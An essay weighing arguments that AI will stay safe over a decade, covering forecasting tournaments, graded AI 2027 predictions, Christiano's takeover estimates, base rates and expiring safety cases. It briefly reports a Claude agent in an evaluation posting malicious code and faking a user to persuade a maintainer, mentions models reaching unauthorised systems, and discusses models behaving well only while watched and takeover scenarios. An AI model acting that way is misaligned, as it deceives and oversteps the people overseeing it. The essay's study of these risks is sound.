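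Few people close to the subject claim that the problem is solved. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree, in a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, that current AI is not aligned and that, on the present path, AI will remain misaligned in ways that evaluations often miss. They recommend treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, one of the main methods that the optimistic argument relies on.

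That method works best when people can tell good answers from bad ones. Over ten years, AI will probably produce more and more work that its trainers can't judge, and no one knows whether the method will still work in those cases. Optimists can reply that people will use AI to help them check AI. That may succeed, but the reassurance then depends on the checking system being trustworthy, which is itself in question. Good behaviour in weaker models can't settle the matter, because a model that shares people's values would produce the same record as one that behaves well only while people can catch it misbehaving.

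### Governments and companies will correct problems in time

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on this argument. In their essay, they stress that institutions shape what AI does, and for catastrophic risks they mainly recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. The argument has historical support, since cars and aircraft became much safer after people investigated crashes and changed the rules.

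If the argument holds over two years, people will notice problems quickly and fix them before the same weakness does serious damage. Companies do fix the problems they find, but finding them can take many months. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its models' security incidents, and the gap in its bioweapon classifiers lasted eleven. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows more than threefold in seven months and almost sevenfold in eleven. As far as anyone knows, neither delay led to a catastrophe, so both problems count as corrected in time. But a company that takes as long to find its next mistake will find it in a much more capable system.

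Correcting the overall pace of development is harder than correcting one company's mistake. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately across all the leading developers, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create such tools. They include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who are in a good position to know.

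Willingness to hold back may be less of an obstacle. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI says of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". That promise is easy to make because no company can do this yet.

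Outside experts are pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and found that most think AI governance is failing. One of their main worries was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. These opinions suggest that the institutions this argument relies on still have to be built, though governments sometimes act quickly after a shock.

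Nobody has tested whether society can correct its mistakes when the first serious failure is irreversible, or when one competitor must stop while the others continue. Car makers and airlines learned from thousands of accidents, none of which threatened the survivors' ability to change the rules. The argument that society will correct AI failures may also weaken as more people believe it, because governments tend to act on a danger when voters are worried about it.

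### Skilled forecasters put the risk very low

The evidence for this argument comes mainly from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the domain experts gave 3%, about eight times as high. The superforecasters also gave a 2.13% chance that, by the same date, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Anyone citing the superforecasters' extinction estimate as proof that AI is safe should also cite the experts' higher estimate.

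These forecasts contain almost nothing that anyone can check soon. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. If humanity survives until then, a forecast of 1% will have been almost as accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score some related questions in 2030, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

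The superforecasters have predicted AI progress badly. Besides misjudging benchmark results, they made forecasts for the price of computing and the cost of the most expensive training run that were soon wrong. Analysts who put the tournament's median forecasts into Cotra's model of AI timelines got a date of about 2090 for transformative AI, compared with 2040 in Cotra's own 2022 forecast. Slower expected progress explains only part of the superforecasters' low extinction estimate. When told to assume that general or transformative AI arrives by 2070, they raised the estimate more than fourfold, but only to somewhat above 1.5%. The rest of their confidence must come from other beliefs, such as that people will keep control of such AI, which the benchmark results don't test.

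Short-run accuracy in this tournament supports neither the superforecasters' low estimate nor the experts' higher one. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions whose outcomes are known with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

The result doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for judging long-run risk, since luck in the accuracy scores would hide a real relationship. In the usual statistical model,

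observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores),

where reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.25. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, and with 169 people, chance alone can easily produce one of that size. The reliability here is invented, but 38 questions, several of which depended on the same burst of progress in language models, can't measure individual skill very precisely. Most of them were also about subjects other than AI.

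Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a team that has won forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe happened before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the different definitions explain some of the gap with the 2.13% estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Only 13 people contributed to Samotsvety's estimate, and they had probably spent longer on the subject than the other forecasters, which could mean that they understood it better or that the subject attracts people who are already worried.

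Karger and colleagues report that four months of argument during the tournament, with rewards for persuasion, did little to change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they don't expect a result that could embarrass them. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern counts against the experts' 3% forecast more than against the superforecasters' 0.38%.

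The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

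Over the next thousand years, however, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. This question covers more kinds of harm than the first, so the answers to the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the sceptics evidently did not believe AI is safe in the long run. Much of their reassurance was about when the harm would come, which makes it similar to the argument that dangerous AI is far off.

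People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with some familiar risks as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Superforecasters have much more practice with probabilities, so their answers would presumably vary less. Even so, a figure like 0.38% looks more precise than any such judgment can be.

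The argument assumes that skill at forecasting questions that close within about a year carries over to forecasting an unprecedented event 78 years away, and the tournament has not yet provided a way to test that assumption.

### Can any of these arguments avoid relying on forecasting skill?

The best reply to this is that some predictions don't rely on the kind of judgment that has done so badly. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know how the moon moves. Similarly, people's poor record of guessing about technology would not count against an argument for AI safety that rested on a known mechanism, a physical limit or a mathematical proof.

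Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk about AI risk, gives the example of physicists at Los Alamos who asked, before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere on fire. They had no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from, but they could calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because people understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

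An argument from mechanism is only as good as its account of the mechanism. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers had predicted. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would not take part in the reaction, and it did. The possibility of such a mistake limits how much any argument of this type can reassure:

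P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from the possible flaw. That would still be very reassuring for AI, so the reply is good if any of the five arguments can use it.

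The superforecasters' estimate only summarises people's judgments, and the expectation that governments and companies will act in time is a forecast about politics. Researchers could strengthen the case for that expectation by building tools to verify a slowdown, but *Pacing the Frontier* says these don't exist yet.

Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence in a small space and on little power, so physical limits do not support the claim that very capable AI is decades away. The Idle Words talk, although sceptical, lists the existence of thinking minds as the first premise of the case for superintelligence. Newport's missing innovations are ideas rather than physical limits, and someone may have them next year or never.

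Alignment is potentially the strongest basis for a long-term safety claim. A proof that some training method always produces safe behaviour could support a claim for ten years or longer, provided that its definition of "safe" was right and companies used the method. No such proof exists for today's large models. A more modest mechanism is to limit what AI can reach, since a system with no connection to a power grid can't switch the grid off. This works without knowing the AI's values, and both sides of the Asterisk statement want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems. But it lasts only as long as people maintain the restriction and the AI can't get round it. Anthropic's four incidents show that models can sometimes reach systems that nobody authorised them to enter, and companies have strong commercial reasons to give AI more access each year.

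Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to arguing from a mechanism, and Narayanan calls their framework "sort of a causal model" of how AI affects the economy and society. Parts of it are solid. Clinical trials take years no matter how clever the drug's designer is, and factories and power lines take time to build. These limits make it unlikely that AI will transform medicine or manufacturing within months. They would support a ten-year claim about safety only if every route to severe harm depended on an equally slow process, and breaking into computer systems does not.

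## If nobody has shown skill at ten years, what follows?

A lack of demonstrated skill at ten years doesn't imply that AI will be dangerous, because warnings of disaster are long-range forecasts too, and nobody has shown skill at those either. Someone who distrusts both has to fall back on a base rate for disaster, which can be negligible or alarming depending on what they compare AI with. It is more sensible to base decisions on shorter-range claims that expire unless somebody renews them than on ten-year claims in either direction.

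### How the warnings have done

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a warning that people can already partly check. It depicts AI automating all programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. It grades most numerical predictions by pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario, and gives an overall figure of about 65%.

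That figure depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they consider those less informative than predictions about what AI can do.

Getting the pace of progress roughly right is also different from showing forecasting skill. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5%, so a forecast of "no change" would have been much closer. AI 2027's revenue forecast was better. It predicted an annualised $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The length of tasks AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in AI 2027's model, but only 66% of the pace in its published graph,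 which contained an error.

The lowest grades were for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors had overestimated this speed-up at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In the AI Futures Project's comments on the grading, they said the overestimate arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, and that they wished they had better data.

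None of these predictions tests whether the disaster will happen, because that depends on what AI does after it has automated research. The authors also doubted that anyone could know with high confidence by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Even if a warning is roughly right about its first year, therefore, that can be little evidence that it is right about its third.

The authors' own expected dates have moved a good deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists when Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early dates are reconstructions from other statements, and the last row applies a later shift of about a year and a half:

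| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's predicted date moved about two and a half years later, so the predicted event was further away at the end of those nine months than at the start. Newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the new median with 2027, which had been the most likely single year. The old median was already later than 2027.

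By April 2026 the forecasts had reversed direction and moved earlier. The forecasters define the milestone for automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of how long the length of tasks AI can complete currently takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the length of task he thought an AI must complete with 80% reliability to reach the milestone from three years to one.

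Revisions in both directions are a better sign than revisions that always go the same way, but they also show how little constrains the dates. In AI Futures Project comments, Lifland explains that he requires a task length of 125 years for the milestone, while Kokotajlo requires one year. Switching to Lifland's figure delays the milestone by only 14 months in their model. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be about 31 months, so progress must accelerate in the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the dependence on this acceleration. Changing the parameter that governs it can move automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

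The authors admit that the milestone will also be hard to score, since no company will ever face the choice that defines it.

Other warnings have similar records. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four open or too early to grade. An "on track" rating is provisional, so most of the eight are still unsettled. Sarma and colleagues cite a longer record, an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. In that analysis, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Experts tended to say that such AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

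The people warning about AI have not shown skill at forecasting ten years ahead. Some of them have been good at noticing how fast AI was improving. That record is evidence against reassurances that assume slow progress, but not evidence that the progress will end in catastrophe.

### A warning with a due date

Paul Christiano's warning of November 2026 covers a period short enough to check. He said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

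A week later, in the interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers move at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

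The last column below compares each forecast with that of an invented sceptic who gives 1% for each one-year event and 3% for the three-year one. It shows how strongly the event's failure to happen would favour the sceptic:

| Event | Christiano's probability | Due | Factor in the sceptic's favour if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year | About 10% | November 2027 | 1.1 |
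| Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About a third | November 2027 | 1.5 |
| AI takeover within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% | November 2029 | 1.9 |

Even if all three periods pass without incident, the sceptic can't claim much. The sceptic also can't simply multiply the factors, because the events are closely related and two of the forecasts are conditional. If companies take some precautions and nothing happens, people will disagree about whether the precautions worked or there was never any danger. Christiano could make the forecast easier to score by saying in advance which precautions would count.

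The forecast about superintelligence is the most useful of the three because it can be checked within a year, people will still be alive to score it if it is wrong, and much of the takeover risk depends on its outcome.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who defend the view of AI as normal technology, argue that governments should ignore numbers like these in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with counts of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory covers technology and government. The third is the forecaster's own judgment,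 which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after spending months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the experts' reasons and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

A good record on other questions doesn't help, they argue, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

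This figure is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. Testing only rare events makes it easier still. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them happens, although that person's forecasts implied a 95% chance of at least one. People can therefore detect exaggerated fears of rare events in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for human extinction, the case that matters most here, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast.

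Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. People who believe AI is powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, though the third argument is weaker. They say an unsure forecaster will rationally choose the high end of their range, because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens. But someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5% under any sound rule, because that is the average of the two. The average is close to the high end because the lower figure adds almost nothing to it.

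*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers mainly as a way to communicate. Words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use for the risk, mean different things to different readers. Probabilities also let people track a changing danger. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. But the reply uses a case that went well, and those forecasts were made only weeks ahead, about a kind of event with many precedents.

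The reply also contains a mistake. Its example is a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, since a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes ten in a million, ten times the sceptic's stated total. The mistake helps the reply's argument, because nobody could have spotted it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "somewhat more concerned" instead of giving numbers.

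Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom, and that "a forecaster said 10%" doesn't do so. That seems right for a burdensome law supported only by a probability estimate. But governments prepare for many dangers whose likelihood is disputed. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about the odds of one.

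The critique applies equally to reassuring numbers, so an estimate of 0.38% is no better a reason to do without a law than 3% is to pass one. The reply also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves believe restricting AI development would increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event.

### What to believe without skill

The fact that nobody knows is not a reason to assume a 50% chance of catastrophe, as some people do, or to assume that there is nothing to worry about, as others do. Someone who gives 50% to catastrophe by 2036 because they don't know, and 50% to catastrophe by 2046 for the same reason, has implied that there is no risk in the ten years between. A probability of exactly zero is no better, because no evidence can raise it.

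The usual fallback is a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened. For an event that has never happened, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer. If someone starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely and then sees n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

For AI catastrophe, the result depends almost entirely on when the count begins:

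| Start of the count | Quiet years so far | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 67% |
| Dartmouth workshop that helped found the field of AI, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| Origin of our species | About 300,000 | 0.003% |

Nobody should adopt any of these figures. The first is high mainly because the rule starts from an alarming assumption, which four years without a catastrophe can hardly change. The last counts hundreds of thousands of years in which there was no AI to cause a catastrophe. They differ by a factor of about 20,000, although the formula and the outcome so far are the same.

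One can also choose a comparison class, a set of past cases that AI resembles, instead of counting years. Past technologies are the reassuring choice, since electricity, cars and computers all frightened people and none ended civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton prefers to compare systems of unequal intelligence. Field reports that he told the Toronto audience there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. A familiar case among related species is the Neanderthals, who disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory.

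Each class leaves out something important. No earlier technology could make plans or conceal what it was doing. But the Neanderthals did not design or train modern humans, and could not switch them off. The disagreement is about which of these features matters, and counting cases can't settle that.

Someone who can't decide which class AI belongs to may divide their confidence between them. Suppose the risk this century is 0.1% if AI turns out to be like past technologies and 30% if it is like a more capable species. A 1% weight on the second class gives an overall risk of 0.4%, and a 10% weight gives 3.1%. These figures are close to the tournament's medians for superforecasters and domain experts, respectively. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows how two careful groups could differ eightfold because of one judgment that neither can prove.

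Evidence can still shift how much weight each view deserves. If AI is an ordinary technology, its failures should look like malfunctions and become rarer as engineers gain experience. If it is more like a rival, capable systems should sometimes treat people as obstacles. Christiano described an example of such behavior from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to complete its assignment, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. Because the agent was pursuing an assigned task rather than seeking power for itself, the case shifts weight toward the rival view only somewhat.

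Someone who hasn't shown skill at forecasting ten years ahead can reasonably give a wide range of probabilities, such as from well below 1% to above 10% over a few decades, if they explain which comparison each end comes from and don't treat either end as the default.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the argument about AI risk is over who has the burden of proof. People who want to develop AI freely say that whoever wants a restriction must justify it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much individual liberty we should give up because of forecasts of AI risk, and proposes dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence. People who fear a catastrophe reply that we don't let a company sell a drug just because nobody has proved it deadly.

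It helps to compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and the precaution removes a fraction f of the risk. Taking it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is greater than

C ÷ (f × L).

A precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion disaster is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%. Two people who estimate the risk at 0.38% and 3% should both take the precaution, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Someone who estimates it at one in a million should not take it.

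The argument for caution can also go wrong, because a large enough L in the formula justifies almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues warn that people could defend every further safety measure this way. They add that excessive caution also harms people, but nobody can count them because nobody knows which inventions a rule prevented. Compliance costs may favour large companies over small ones, and limits on AI may weaken its use in defence. A badly designed rule could even make f negative, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would do this.

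The harms also differ in whether people can undo them. Governments can repeal a rule, though the companies that profit from it may resist, and repeal can't recover the lost time. If a reassurance about extinction is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. Most decisions about AI fall between these extremes. A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, but once the company publishes the model's weights, other people keep their copies.

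So whoever proposes the step that is harder to reverse should bear more of the burden of proof. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a very capable model should give the public strong evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities, since removable safeguards can't support that claim for long. A government that wants to ban open models permanently should also give strong evidence. A temporary restriction during testing, or a limited release that the company can end, requires less evidence.

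This rule doesn't settle every case. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve, and that a pause is easier to reverse than a theft. But if a rival caught up during the pause, the companies that paused couldn't undo that either. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

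### Giving reassurances an expiry date

Even if nobody can support a ten-year claim, people can still act on a six-month one, as long as they notice when the six months are over. A reassuring claim should therefore state the date it expires and what happens if nobody has renewed it by then. For example, a company might have to stop giving its models new kinds of access until a new assessment is ready. Without a consequence like this, people tend to keep using an expired claim because it is the latest one available.

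METR's six-month assessment of OpenAI ran out on 19 May 2026, and the Frontier Risk Report that METR published that day covered only February and March. The next evaluation of an OpenAI model on METR's list is dated 26 June, more than five weeks later. The list has nine evaluation reports for 2025 and two so far for 2026. METR has also carried out two larger risk assessments this year, so it isn't necessarily doing less work, but the gaps between checks on individual models are longer.

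The right interval depends on how fast AI is improving. This is how many times longer the tasks that AI can handle become between one review and the next:

| Time between reviews | If task length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

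Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Language models drafted most of their report for RAND, while people directed, checked and revised it, so its factual statements need checking against the sources it cites. The conclusion about annual assessments follows from the arithmetic in the table, so it doesn't depend on those sources.

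The safety case, a format from engineering, suits claims that expire. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so when something changes, a reader can find which claim has lost its support. Each smaller claim can also have its own expiry date. A measurement of what a model can do may be valid for some months, while a statement that a safeguard is switched on is valid only until somebody changes the software. If the main claim depends on all the smaller ones, it expires when the first of them does.

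METR's proposal for informing the public about AI companies divides the evidence in a similar way. One analysis would cover incidents inside a company, and whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour. Another would examine whether AI agents working there could cause serious harm without being caught. A third would estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. This estimate could show that the first two analyses need renewing early, because faster progress makes them out of date sooner. The scheme depends on companies agreeing to produce and share the evidence.

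### Triggers for looking again

Something important may change well before an assessment expires, so Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers agree in advance on observable events that would prompt a reassessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

Yet the same report warns against letting such indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone of this kind dramatically changed policy. People argued about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen.

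The two recommendations are compatible if the trigger requires people to look again rather than to take a particular action. But a trigger that requires only a meeting is easy to ignore, and a company under pressure may decide at every meeting that the situation is still acceptable. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline for the decision in advance, with a temporary limit that applies until someone decides.

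The trigger also has to come early enough. While evaluators measure a model and publish the result, AI keeps improving, and the measurement may be too low. To allow for both, the trigger should be no higher than

danger level ÷ (growth during the delay × possible measurement error).

Suppose the danger level is a task length of 20 hours, publication takes four months, ability doubles in that time, and the measurement could be half the true value. The trigger must then be five hours. By that rule, OpenAI would have needed a new assessment after releasing GPT-5.2 in December 2025, only a month after METR's assessment of its predecessor. No known disaster followed, so this would look like a false alarm. A few false alarms are tolerable if they lead only to new assessments, but if one stops all work at a company, people will soon demand a higher threshold.

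For the same reason, different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for actual job losses before helping displaced workers, provided that they have built the programmes beforehand. Some investments, such as building the government's ability to test AI systems, are useful on any timeline and need no trigger.

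### Questions that can be scored in time

Although forecasters can't practise on catastrophes, they can practise on questions that close in six to 24 months, the range Sarma and colleagues recommend for new tournaments. The State of AI Report, an annual review, already makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast a year of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half.

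These records are still small. With 69 predictions, the State of AI Report's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 60% because of sampling error alone, and even an exact figure wouldn't show skill without a baseline. But participants get feedback soon enough to use it. In the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, machine learning researchers were better calibrated than in the first, although superforecasters still underestimated progress.

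Most such questions concern benchmarks and revenue, but questions about the premises of reassuring claims would be more useful for judging those claims. For example, will a company discover within a year that one of its safeguards had been off for more than a month? Will an evaluator withdraw a published risk rating or change it to a higher one? Unlike catastrophe, these events offer many cases to study, so the answers would replace guesses about how often premises fail. Among 50 independent premises followed for a year, evaluators would expect about five failures if each premise had a 90% chance of holding, and one or none if each had a 99% chance. Over a decade, four such premises would have a 1.5% chance of all holding at the lower annual rate and a 67% chance at the higher one.

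Good results on these questions would show how long an assessment usually stays valid, which is what someone setting an expiry date needs to know. They still wouldn't give anyone skill at ten years.

### When renewal becomes routine

When a safety claim is renewed every few months, approving it can become a habit. The people who prepare the assessment expect it to pass, as it did last time, and the reviewers have a deadline. After enough renewals, reviewers start asking whether anything has gone wrong instead of whether the system is safe, and they treat years without an incident as the evidence of safety.

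Something like this happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so preparing the case became largely a paperwork exercise that repeated this assumption instead of testing it.

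More frequent reviews may make this worse. METR's review of one part of Anthropic's February report took two months. If the company had to renew its claims every quarter, a review of that depth would leave only a month before the next renewal. Reviewers would have to work faster or rely more on their previous conclusions.

The objection is a good reason to change how renewal works, but not to return to claims without an end date, which nobody would review at all. Claims could lapse by default, so that reviewers have to argue for renewing them rather than for stopping them. Developers could also write down beforehand which results would make them withhold approval, because a review that would approve the claim whatever the results doesn't test it.

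An organiser could also test reviewers by occasionally giving them an assessment with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a safeguard that was never switched on, and recording how often they object. If they approve 19 out of 20 genuine assessments and 19 out of 20 flawed ones, their approval carries no information about whether an assessment has such a flaw, however carefully they seem to work. Failing this test would show that reviewers can't be relied on to catch even known kinds of danger, but passing it wouldn't prove that they can catch new ones, because the organiser can only plant flaws of kinds already thought of.
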